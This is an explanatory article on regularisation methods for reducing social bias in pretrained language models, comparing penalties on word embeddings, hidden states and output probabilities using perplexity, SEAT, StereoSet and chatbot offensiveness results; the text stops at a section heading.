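# Embedding-level and sentence-level regularisation for debiasing pretrained language models

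## What the two kinds of penalty are and how their effects are measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. It learns those probabilities from large collections of human writing, and picks up the stereotypes in that writing along with grammar and facts. Debiasing methods try to weaken those stereotypes. Some change the training data, and some filter the output. Others use regularisation, in which the developer adds a penalty to the training loss (the number that training reduces) that grows when the model treats two groups differently. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) classes regularisation as an in-training method because it changes how the model learns.

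Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give an example of the problem in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They had GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence about an accountant. A commercial sentiment classifier scored the continuations about the baker as systematically more positive.

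Sensitive tokens are words that name or imply a group the model should treat fairly, such as "baker", "she" or "Libya". A counterfactual input is a copy of a text in which only one sensitive token has been swapped for another. Most penalties act either on the vectors that represent sensitive words (embedding-level) or on a representation of the sentence or prefix around them (sentence-level). Authors use both labels loosely, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to trace one sentence through a model.

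### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in the type of transformer used in GPT-style text generators.

Software first splits the prefix "My friend is a baker" into, say, five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in the word-embedding table, a matrix with one row of numbers, called a vector, for every item in the vocabulary. At this point, "baker" has the same vector as it would in any other sentence.

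The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from the positions it has access to. A feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that position alone. For one position:

state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

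The running result is the hidden state. It is also called a contextual embedding because, from the first layer on, the vector at "baker" also depends on "My friend is a". After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary item. The softmax function then exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total to give probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equations, so this description still applies to models newer than the small ones used in most debiasing experiments.

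In a GPT-style model, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. Replacing "baker" with "nurse" at the end of the five-token prefix therefore leaves the hidden states at the first four positions unchanged in every layer. The hidden states differ only at the fifth position, and the model predicts the next word from the final-layer hidden state there. So when a sensitive token ends a prefix, the hidden state at that token is both the contextual embedding of a word and the model's representation of the prefix.

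Masked language models such as Google's BERT learn by filling in blanked-out tokens, and each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. So swapping "baker" for "nurse" in BERT can shift the hidden state of every token in the sentence.

### Where a penalty can act

The embedding table is the earliest part of the model that a penalty can target. In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, Bordia and Bowman (2019) penalised the part of each word vector that lies in a gender subspace, the few directions along which pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ most. They applied the penalty only to words that should be neutral. The training program recomputes it at every step from the table alone, without using any sentences. Their model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, but it starts from the same kind of table.

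A penalty can also apply further inside the model, to the hidden state at a particular word. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) fine-tuned BERT and four similar models with this kind of penalty on stereotyped words such as "nurse", computing each hidden state in real sentences that contain the word. The penalty is the squared inner product of that state with the average vector of a gendered word such as "she", so it is zero when the two vectors are at right angles.

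Huang and colleagues also penalise the hidden state at a sensitive token. They call this "embedding regularisation", although the embedding table does not appear in the formula. They compare the state after a prefix with the state after its counterfactual, using cosine distance:

cosine distance between *a* and *b* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The vectors *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3) have an inner product *a* · *b* of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

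"Embedding-level" therefore covers penalties on two quantities, the embedding table and the hidden state. A penalty on the table changes a word's starting vector in every sentence. If the penalty is on the hidden state, it can change any weight that feeds into that state, and training may satisfy it while barely changing the table.

"Sentence-level" covers three kinds of penalty. Kaneko and Bollegala use the term for the version of their penalty that is summed over every token in the sentence, while their "token-level" version includes only the target word. They apply each version to the first layer, the last layer or all layers, which makes six settings.

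Other methods pool the token vectors into a single vector for the whole sentence and compute the loss on that. BERT-type models put a special classification token at the start of each input, and its final hidden state often serves as the sentence vector. *MABEL* (2022), a method for reducing gender bias, passes that state through one more linear layer and a tanh function when it tests sentence vectors for bias. Another common choice is to average all the token vectors.

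The remaining sense comes from Huang and colleagues' sentiment regularisation. They feed the hidden states of the two prefixes into a small sentiment classifier and penalise the distance between its two outputs. Differences between "baker" and "nurse" that don't change the classifier's output add nothing to the penalty.

A penalty can also be applied to the model's output. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) applied theirs to the output probabilities, and training adjusted the rest of the network accordingly.

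| Where the penalty acts | What it computes | Example | The authors' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding table | Size of the gender component in neutral words' vectors | Bordia and Bowman | Bias regularisation |
| Hidden state at a target word | Squared inner product with gendered words' vectors | Kaneko and Bollegala | Token-level |
| Hidden state at a sensitive token that ends a prefix | Cosine distance to the counterfactual's state | Huang and colleagues | Embedding regularisation |
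| Hidden states at every token of a sentence | Squared inner products, summed over tokens | Kaneko and Bollegala | Sentence-level |
| One pooled sentence vector | Mismatch between the vectors of paired sentences | Methods that train paired sentences to match | Usually sentence-level |
| Classifier output for a prefix | Distance to the output for the counterfactual | Huang and colleagues | Sentiment regularisation |
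| Next-word probabilities | Gap between gendered words | Qian and colleagues | Gender-equalizing loss |

These distinctions determine what a comparison can show. A loss summed over tokens constrains every vector in the sentence. A pooled loss constrains one vector, so individual tokens can vary as long as the pooled vector satisfies the loss. A classifier loss constrains only some features of one vector. Kaneko and Bollegala's comparison keeps the formula fixed and varies the number of tokens. Huang and colleagues start both penalties from the state after the sensitive token and vary how much of that vector the penalty covers. Sentence-level penalties could easily outperform embedding-level ones in one of these experiments but not the other, and the results would not conflict.

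### The combined loss, and what lambda does

Whatever the penalty acts on, the usual recipe has the same form:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × fairness loss

The language-modelling loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The regularisation strength is λ (lambda), and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

λ sets how much the language-modelling loss can rise for a given cut in the fairness loss. A change to the weights that cuts the fairness loss by 0.01 lowers the total as long as it raises the language-modelling loss by less than 0.01 × λ. With λ = 1, this allows almost no damage to prediction. If λ is 100, the language-modelling loss can rise by up to 1, which would reduce the probability the model gives the right next token to a little over a third of its previous value, on (geometric) average.

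Raising λ usually reduces measured bias, up to a point. Bordia and Bowman found an optimal range beyond which the model became unstable and predicted text less well. Huang and colleagues describe the extreme case for their hidden-state penalty, in which the model learns to ignore the sensitive token altogether. Such a model is perfectly fair by any counterfactual test, but it is of little use when the text should depend on that token, such as when a user wants a text about a baker.

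Values of λ cannot be compared directly across papers because the penalties are on different scales. Bordia and Bowman tried values from 0.001 to 1 with a penalty that sums squared lengths over a whole list of words. Huang and colleagues report values from 1 to 1,000, but their penalty is a cosine distance that cannot exceed 2, so the larger values do not imply proportionally stronger regularisation. Kaneko and Bollegala use a different objective, which gives a weight of 0.2 to the bias term and 0.8 to a term that keeps hidden states close to those of the original model. The second term preserves the original vectors directly, but it preserves the model's predictions only through those vectors.

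A projection, by contrast, acts on a model that has finished training. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested two projection methods, SentenceDebias and Iterative Nullspace Projection. Both find directions in the vector space that carry information about an attribute such as gender, then subtract each representation's component along those directions. This removes the component completely, with no λ to adjust, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

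A penalty and a projection can target the same component. Bordia and Bowman's penalty, for example, is the squared size of the component that a projection would delete. But a penalty only pushes that component towards zero, and the rest of the model can adapt while the language-modelling loss still applies. Testing whether that adaptation preserves fluency requires measuring how well the model predicts text as well as how biased it is.

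### Perplexity and pseudo-perplexity

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on text held out from training, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their mean is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 0.25. If a fairness penalty halves the last probability to 0.0625, perplexity rises to about 5.

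Averaging over a long test set can hide such damage. If one token in a hundred follows a sensitive word, and the penalty halves the model's probability for each of those tokens but leaves the others unchanged, a perplexity of 18 would rise only to about 18.1. Huang and colleagues therefore report a second perplexity, computed only on test articles that contain at least one sensitive token. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because most words even in those articles may be unrelated to the sensitive one.

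Masked models need a substitute for ordinary perplexity because they do not predict text from left to right. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) masks each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives the masked tokens, based on all the others, to get the pseudo-log-likelihood. Averaging this sum per token, changing the sign and taking the exponential gives the pseudo-perplexity. *SLING* (2022), a test suite for Chinese grammar, uses ordinary perplexity for left-to-right models and pseudo-perplexity for masked ones.

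Perplexity and pseudo-perplexity look similar but are not comparable. Salazar and colleagues show why with the phrase "San Francisco". GPT-2 assigns it a log-probability of −8.693, nearly all of which comes from predicting "San" without any context. RoBERTa, a masked model, predicts "San" with "Francisco" visible, and its corresponding score is −1.006. Over two tokens, these scores give a perplexity of about 77 for GPT-2 and a pseudo-perplexity of about 1.7 for RoBERTa, although both models assign "Francisco" about the same probability after "San".

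Meade and colleagues report the same large gap between undebiased models on Wikipedia text, where BERT has a pseudo-perplexity of 4.5 and GPT-2 a perplexity of 30.2. Only comparing the same model before and after debiasing shows how much a penalty harms language modelling.

Salazar and colleagues warn that even two masked models have comparable pseudo-perplexities only if they split words into the same pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the original method also inflates the scores of words outside the vocabulary. The model splits these words into several pieces, and the visible pieces help it predict the masked one. Kauf and Ivanova correct this by also masking the pieces that follow it in the same word.

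### SEAT and StereoSet

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, sorts bias measures by whether they use the model's vectors, its probabilities or the text it generates. Huang and colleagues' fairness scores belong to the third group because they compare the sentiment of texts generated from counterfactual prompts. Much of the other work relies on one test of vectors and one test of probabilities.

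The test of vectors is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. It adapts an older test for single words by inserting each word into bland templates such as "This is …" and taking the model's vector for the resulting sentence. The test needs two sets of target sentences, X and Y (with male and female names, for instance), and two sets of attribute sentences, A and B (career words and family words). Each target sentence *w* gets an association score:

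*s*(*w*) = mean cosine similarity of *w* with A − mean cosine similarity of *w* with B

Cosine similarity is 1 minus cosine distance. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

*d* = (mean of *s* over X − mean of *s* over Y) / standard deviation of *s* over X and Y together

An effect size of zero means the test found no difference in association, but May and colleagues do not conclude from this that there is no bias. A permutation test reshuffles the target sentences between X and Y to check whether *d* is larger than chance would produce.

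A simple encoder that averages word vectors scored 1.56 on a test of a harmless association (flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant) and 1.74 on a test of male and female names with career and family. The large version of BERT scored 0.62 and 0.08 on the same tests. Debiasing papers mostly use gender tests 6 to 8, which cover names with career and family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts, in that order.

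Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a penalty that halved every association score would leave the effect size *d* unchanged. The result also depends on which vector the experimenter uses to represent the sentence. May and colleagues used the classification token's vector for BERT and the last token's vector for GPT, so a penalty applied to some other vector may barely change *d*.

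*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests the probabilities a model assigns, using 16,995 items that crowdworkers in the United States wrote about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option. In one example, a housekeeper may be Mexican, American or "a round". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50. The language-modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the meaningless one, and the ideal is 100.

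Neither score means much alone. A model that picks at random has a perfect stereotype score of 50, but its language-modelling score is also only 50. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the language-modelling score by the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus the stereotype score, then dividing by 50. For regularisation, the drawback is that the combined score can hide a loss of language-modelling ability in exchange for less stereotyping. A model with scores of 90 for language modelling and 60 for stereotypes gets 72. If a penalty lowers the stereotype score to 55 and the language-modelling score to 80, the result is still 72. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) still uses a version of the combined score, reversed so that 0 is best, for models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision.

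### Fluency and relevance

Debiasing papers often claim to preserve fluency, meaning that the model still handles grammatical, natural, predictable text. Perplexity is an indirect measure of this because it scores how well the model predicts human writing, not the quality of the text it generates. Salazar and colleagues treat fluency as acceptability, roughly whether people would judge a sentence well formed and meaningful, and separate it from adequacy, which is faithfulness to a source.

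In their speech-recognition example, the two differ. A speaker said "clapping truth into jail", and the recogniser's best guess began "clasping truth and". When GPT-2 was used to help choose among the candidate transcripts, the chosen one began "class in truth and". This transcript replaced a rare word with common ones and was further from what the speaker had said.

In open-ended generation, the counterpart of adequacy is relevance to the prompt. A model may keep its perplexity and still continue "My friend is a baker" with fluent sentences that would suit a friend in any job. A strong penalty on the hidden state encourages such generic continuations. Huang and colleagues check for relevance by counting the continuations whose sentence vector has a cosine similarity above 0.4 with that of the prompt and, separately, those that mention the sensitive word.

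## Penalising the word-embedding table: gender in small language models and chatbots

The embedding table was a natural first target for a fairness penalty because researchers already knew how to find gender in it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) showed that gender bias in pretrained word vectors lies along a direction. It also gave a procedure for removing that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "receptionist", while keeping it in gendered words such as "queen".

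Applying that procedure to a trained language model badly damages its predictions. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time) on Wikipedia articles, then removed the gender component from its embedding table. The average gap between an occupation's log-probability after "He is a" and after "She is a" fell by 72%, but perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128 because the later layers had adapted to the old vectors and worked poorly with the new ones.

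Deleting the component before training has the opposite problem. Lu and colleagues tried this on a system that identifies which words in a text refer to the same person, and that updates its embedding table during training. Bias fell by only 15%, and they concluded that training had restored what they removed.

A penalty should avoid both problems, because the later layers can adapt as the table changes and the gender component cannot increase again without raising the loss.

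### How the projection penalty works

Bordia and Bowman trained a three-layer LSTM from scratch, with 1,150 hidden units and word vectors of 400 numbers. For each pair of words that differ in gender, such as "man" and "woman", their method takes the two word vectors *u* and *v* and computes the half-difference (*u* − *v*)/2. Subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, so subtracting "queen" from "king" removes most of the royal meaning and keeps the gender. The half-differences become the rows of a matrix *C*.

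No single row isolates gender, because "king" and "queen" also differ in other ways. Singular value decomposition finds what the rows have in common by returning perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the rows lies along each. Bordia and Bowman keep the first few, enough to cover half the variation, as the columns of a matrix *B*. These columns span the gender subspace.

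A second matrix, *N*, holds the vectors of the words that should be neutral. The product *NB* contains the inner product of every neutral word with every gender direction, and the penalty is

*L*<sub>B</sub> = λ‖*NB*‖²<sub>F</sub>

where the squared Frobenius norm, ‖·‖²<sub>F</sub>, is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Suppose the vectors have two numbers each and the only gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). If "nurse" is (2, 1), its inner product with that direction is 2.0. If "engineer" is (−1, 0), its inner product is −0.6. The penalty is then λ × (4 + 0.36). Its gradient moves each word along the gender direction only, and moves "nurse" more than three times as far as "engineer" in a single step. Full removal would leave "nurse" at (0.8, −0.6).

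The gender subspace itself shifts during training, because the vectors that define it do.

The published word lists put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. This does not affect the subspace, because reversing the sign of a row in *C* leaves the directions unchanged. It would distort the bias scores, though, if Bordia and Bowman used the same lists to count gendered words.

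A more serious limitation is that the penalty covers only the input table. The vector (0.8, −0.6) has no gender component, but it still identifies "nurse", so the layers above can learn that "she" often follows it. Bordia and Bowman acknowledge that bias can enter through the model's other parameters. They also tried penalising the output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next words. Penalising both sets raised perplexity much more than penalising either alone, so they report results only for the input table.

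### Bias and perplexity at each strength

For each value of λ, Bordia and Bowman had the model generate about a million tokens and counted which words appeared near gendered ones. A word's bias score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability near female words to its probability near male words, so zero is neutral. The table gives the mean absolute score. The "fixed" version gives equal weight to the ten words on each side. The "infinite" version counts words at any distance, with weights that shrink by 5% per word.

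| λ | Penn Treebank: fixed | Infinite | Perplexity | WikiText-2: fixed | Infinite | Perplexity | CNN/Daily Mail: fixed | Infinite | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 62.6 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 67.7 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 118.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.43 | 62.7 | 0.69 | 2.32 | 67.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 62.8 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 67.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.30 | 62.5 | 0.65 | 2.26 | 67.9 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 116.5 |
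| 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.91 | 62.5 | 0.70 | 2.25 | 69.1 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 116.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 3.43 | 63.4 | 0.65 | 2.07 | 69.4 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 121.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 2.42 | 62.6 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 69.6 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 120.6 |

The largest improvement was on a 1% sample of CNN/Daily Mail, a news collection. Without the penalty, a typical word was about 1.7 times as likely to appear near one gender's words as near the other's (assuming natural logarithms). With λ = 0.5, the ratio was about 1.4 and perplexity also fell slightly. But with λ = 1, bias was higher than with no penalty.

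Scores for individual words show the same instability. "Lawyer" leaned male at −0.47 without the penalty, was close to neutral at −0.10 with λ = 0.5, and was back at −0.50 with λ = 1. "Designer" leaned female at 0.80 without the penalty and 0.69 with λ = 0.5, but had a much stronger male lean of −1.53 with λ = 1.

The infinite-context scores improve at every strength on WikiText-2 but get worse at every strength on the other two corpora. On CNN/Daily Mail, λ = 0.5 nearly doubles the mean score, from 0.43 to 0.79. Bordia and Bowman write that both kinds of context show the same pattern, but their results don't support this.

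They prefer another measure, the slope of a regression of each word's bias score in the generated text on its score in the training text. A slope of 1 would mean the model fully reproduces the training bias. On CNN/Daily Mail with λ = 0.5, the slope drops from 0.22 to 0.14 in the fixed context and from 0.29 to 0.20 in the infinite one. The slope falls while the mean rises, which suggests that the generated text follows the training text's stereotypes less closely but contains new skews unrelated to them.

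The penalty never raises perplexity much, adding less than 1 point on Penn Treebank and about 2 on WikiText-2. Bordia and Bowman argue that perplexity must rise as bias falls, because an unbiased model gives male and female words equal probability. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, perplexity fell at the two lower penalty strengths. These results don't show that the models write well. Even without the penalty, one generated sample contains the phrase "allegedly killed himself by suspicious points".

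### A re-test, and a penalty on the output

Qian and colleagues tested the projection penalty again a few months later, as a baseline for their own method. They trained a smaller LSTM, with two layers of 300 units, on about 8 million tokens of Daily Mail articles. Because Bordia and Bowman's results had varied so much with λ, they searched for the best value and reported only the results for that value.

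At each position *t* in the training text, their own loss compares the output probabilities of the two words in each of *G* gendered pairs:

*L*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) = (1/*G*) × Σ |log(probability of female word / probability of male word)|

If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.04 and "man" a probability of 0.01, that pair contributes log 4, or 1.39, to the sum. Equal probabilities contribute nothing. The loss compares words only within a pair, so it pushes the probabilities of "actor" and "actress" closer together but has no direct effect on whether the text is about actors or politicians.

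Qian and colleagues measured bias with five scores. Two count which words appear near gendered ones in generated text, as Bordia and Bowman did. The first uses raw counts, and the second adjusts for how often the model mentions each gender. Two more use templates. One compares the probabilities of "man" and "woman" after a prefix such as "The doctor is a", and the other compares the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a". The last score measures whether an occupation's vector is closer to male words or to their female counterparts.

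| Model | Perplexity | Co-occurrence, raw | Co-occurrence, adjusted | Gendered word after occupation | Occupation after gendered word | Embedding bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 117.8 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 0.528 |
| Projection penalty | 114.4 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 0.373 |
| Gender-swapped training data | 118.0 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 0.268 |
| Output loss, λ = 0.01 | 118.6 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 0.077 |
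| Output loss, λ = 0.5 | 120.3 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| Output loss, λ = 1 | 121.0 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Output loss, λ = 2 | 123.2 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| Output loss, λ = 0.5, with swapped data | 118.0 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.000 |

The projection penalty gave the lowest perplexity of any model, including the one with no debiasing. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a slight regularising effect, the usual benefit of limiting how closely a model can fit its training text. Bordia and Bowman also found lower perplexity on text from the same newspaper, which fits that explanation.

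The penalty cut embedding bias, its direct target, by 29%, but both occupation scores got worse. After an occupation, the unpenalised model made one word of a gendered pair about 4 times as likely as the other, on average (geometric mean). With the penalty, it was more than 6 times as likely. The layers above the embedding table evidently compensated for the reduction in the table's bias.

The raw co-occurrence score improved from 0.531 to 0.381, but this seems to be because the ratio of male to female words in the model's text fell from 1.42 to 1.03. When the score is adjusted for this ratio, bias rises from 0.282 to 0.329. The adjusted score is also closer than the raw one to Bordia and Bowman's, so the re-test did not reproduce their improvement.

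The output loss nearly eliminated both occupation biases, and a λ of 0.01 achieved most of the reduction while raising perplexity by less than 1 point. The score of zero for gendered words after occupations is limited evidence of debiasing, because that score uses almost the same formula as the loss and the same list of pairs. The other occupation score is better evidence, because the loss never compares the probabilities of occupations, though the score's absolute size is hard to interpret. By the published formula, a score of 97.8 would mean average probability ratios of around 10<sup>42</sup>, so the authors probably left out one of the averaging steps. Comparisons between models should still hold.

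Co-occurrence bias fell much more slowly. At λ = 0.01 the raw score was only 7% lower, although the score for gendered words after occupations had dropped by 92%. One likely reason is that the loss weights every pair equally, so "he" and "she" count no more than "congressman" and "congresswoman", even though they appear far more often in real text.

### Why a loss on the output changed the embeddings

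The strangest result in the table is that the output loss reduced embedding bias far more than the penalty designed for it, to 0.002 against 0.373. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that their loss adjusts the whole network, and the softmax function shows how. The softmax total is the same for both words in a pair, so it cancels. With *h* for the hidden state and *o* for a word's output vector, and apart from a constant for each word,

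log(probability of female word / probability of male word) = *h* · (*o*<sub>female</sub> − *o*<sub>male</sub>)

Training can bring this towards zero by making the two output vectors alike or by keeping gender out of the hidden state *h*. The second route changes the embedding table, because the LSTM computes *h* from the vectors of the preceding words. When "The nurse is a" produces a state that favours "woman", the gradient passes back to the vector for "nurse" and changes it. Training also changes the vectors for "he" and "she". If "actor" and "actress" must be equally likely after either pronoun, keeping the pronouns' vectors apart does less to reduce the loss.

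An embedding bias of zero can therefore mean either that occupations have moved to a point halfway between male and female words, or that the male and female words have converged. The score does not distinguish between these cases, and the second would be a problem for a model that has to identify who "she" refers to.

The output loss also applies where a gender preference isn't a stereotype. After "The king married the", a good model should prefer "queen" to "king", but the loss penalises that preference too. Qian and colleagues left a context-aware version to future work.

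### The output loss in transformers

In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) later adapted the output loss to DialoGPT, a transformer chatbot model trained on Reddit conversations, and extended it from gender to race, religion and sexual orientation. Their version applies only where one of the paired terms occurs in the training text. They found significant bias in DialoGPT on two of the five dimensions tested, and some of their four debiasing methods reduced it without harming the model's performance on dialogue tasks. The survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 method for BERT that combines the output loss with a second loss that breaks up clusters of stereotyped words such as "delicate" and "pink".

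The test closest to Qian and colleagues' own is on GPT-2. *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the output loss with its own method, which fine-tunes only the embeddings of occupation words. In the two larger versions, with 774 million and 1.56 billion parameters, the output loss raised perplexity by 4 to 5%, from 16.4 to 17.1 and from 14.8 to 15.5. In the two smaller versions, perplexity reached 10<sup>32</sup> and 10<sup>46</sup>. Guessing at random from the vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 50,000, so something clearly went wrong. One of the projection methods also produced enormous values in both smaller models, which suggests that the problem was in the experimental set-up rather than in this particular loss.

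Fairness did not clearly improve in the larger models. On StereoSet items about gender and occupation, the stereotype score fell from 52.1 to 44.4 in one and from 55.1 to 44.4 in the other, which left both slightly further from the ideal of 50. The language-modelling score dropped to 79.0 in both. Both models also have the same SEAT-6 effect size, 0.8263, so a copying error is possible.

*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) gives clearer evidence of how much a loss of this general kind harms language modelling. It fine-tunes masked models, including BERT, to move their outputs towards a chosen target distribution. Without an ordinary language-modelling term, the fairness loss raised language-modelling loss by 12 to 56%. Adding that term reduced the increase by 5 to 7 points in the smaller BERT, with bias about the same or slightly lower.

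Researchers have also moved on from next-word templates in measuring occupational bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) has models write stories of up to 300 words about people in 284 occupations. Some prompts state the person's gender and others leave the model to supply it.

### Pulling gendered words together in chatbots

Bordia and Bowman moved neutral words away from gender. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, did something blunter and moved the gendered words towards each other. Their chatbot used one three-layer LSTM to read a message and another to write the reply, and they trained it on about 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter. The new loss was

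total loss = original loss + *k* × Σ ‖*e*<sub>w</sub> − *e*<sub>w′</sub>‖

where *e*<sub>w</sub> and *e*<sub>w′</sub> are the embeddings of a pair such as "he" and "she", and *k*, set to 0.5, plays the part of λ.

The formula uses the distance between the two vectors rather than its square. A squared penalty pulls the vectors together less strongly as they get closer, so a small difference usually remains. The unsquared distance pulls with the same strength however close they are, so it can close the gap completely unless the original loss pushes the two words apart more strongly than *k* pulls them together.

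Liu, Dacon and colleagues tested the model on 300,000 pairs of messages that were identical except for their gendered words. A classifier judged 36.8% of the original model's replies to male messages offensive, and 40.1% of its replies to female messages. With the penalty, both rates were 22.98%. Every other gender gap they measured also went to zero, including those in positive and negative sentiment and in the use of career and family words.

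They ran the same test for race, using pairs of standard and African American English words such as "this" and "dis". The original model used 0.081 unpleasant words per reply to standard English and 0.134 per reply to African American English. The penalty reduced these rates to 0.0046 and 0.0047.

Gaps of exactly zero across 300,000 pairs suggest that the model gave the same reply to both messages. If "he" and "she" have the same vector, the network receives the same input either way. The replies also became blander. Family words fell from 0.02–0.04 per reply to 0.0014, and career words almost disappeared. Liu, Dacon and colleagues warned that similar replies to both groups might reduce diversity. They measured the diversity of the original model's replies but did not report it for the penalised model.

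A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), includes the missing figures. The researchers used the penalty as a baseline, with *k* = 0.25, on data from Twitter and from Reddit discussions of films. They measured relevance with BLEU, which scores how many words and short phrases a reply shares with the one a person wrote. They measured diversity with Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, the numbers of different words and different two-word sequences as a percentage of all the words generated.

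| Measure | Twitter, original | Twitter, penalised | Reddit, original | Reddit, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies to male / female messages | 17.5% / 22.3% | 24.1% / 24.1% | 21.3% / 27.3% | 48.1% / 48.1% |
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 7.40 | 6.90 | 11.92 | 12.04 |
| BLEU-2 (up to two words) | 2.11 | 2.17 | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Distinct-2 | 2.90 | 1.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

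The gender gap vanished again, but this time the model became more offensive to everyone. On Reddit, nearly half of its replies were offensive, well above the earlier rate for either gender. The penalty equalises the rate of offensive replies without controlling its level, so the shared rate can be higher or lower than before.

The effect on quality was mixed. Diversity fell by about a third on Twitter and rose on Reddit, while BLEU barely changed except for a small drop in single-word overlap on Twitter. These scores come from the general test sets, which include messages with no gendered words, so they may understate the change in quality for the messages the penalty affects most.

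The sample replies show that damage more directly. One message said that a poor boy was sick, and its counterpart said the same of a girl. The penalised model answered each by saying "I don't think she is" twice. It had lost the information it needed to choose the right pronoun.

Liu, Wang and colleagues instead trained the chatbot against a classifier, trying to remove biased gender words while keeping legitimate ones such as "actress". On Twitter, the chatbot produced offensive replies to 12.8% of male messages and 13.3% of female ones, and Distinct-2 rose to 3.46. It also got the boy's pronoun right, but when told he was sick, it replied that he is "a very handsome man".

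## Two penalties on the hidden state after a sensitive word: how they work

Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2019, published 2020) used two penalties that act on the hidden state just after a sensitive word. Embedding regularisation reduces every difference between two such words, while sentiment regularisation aims to reduce only the difference in sentiment. They faced a trade-off similar to one seen with word vectors, where giving "he" and "she" the same vector closed the gap between a chatbot's replies to male and female messages but left the chatbot unable to choose the right pronoun. They tested both penalties on transformers with 257 million and 708 million parameters.

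The penalties aim to make the model's continuations of "My friend is a baker" and "My friend is an accountant" about equally positive, though they can differ in subject. More precisely, if a classifier scores the sentiment of many continuations of each prefix from 0 to 1, the two sets of scores should have nearly the same distribution.

Huang and colleagues measure the gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance. At any threshold from 0 to 1, the share of continuations that score higher may differ between the two sets. The distance is the average size of that difference over all thresholds. If every continuation about the baker scored 0.7 and every one about the accountant scored 0.5, the distance would be 0.2.

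### Why the penalties use hidden states

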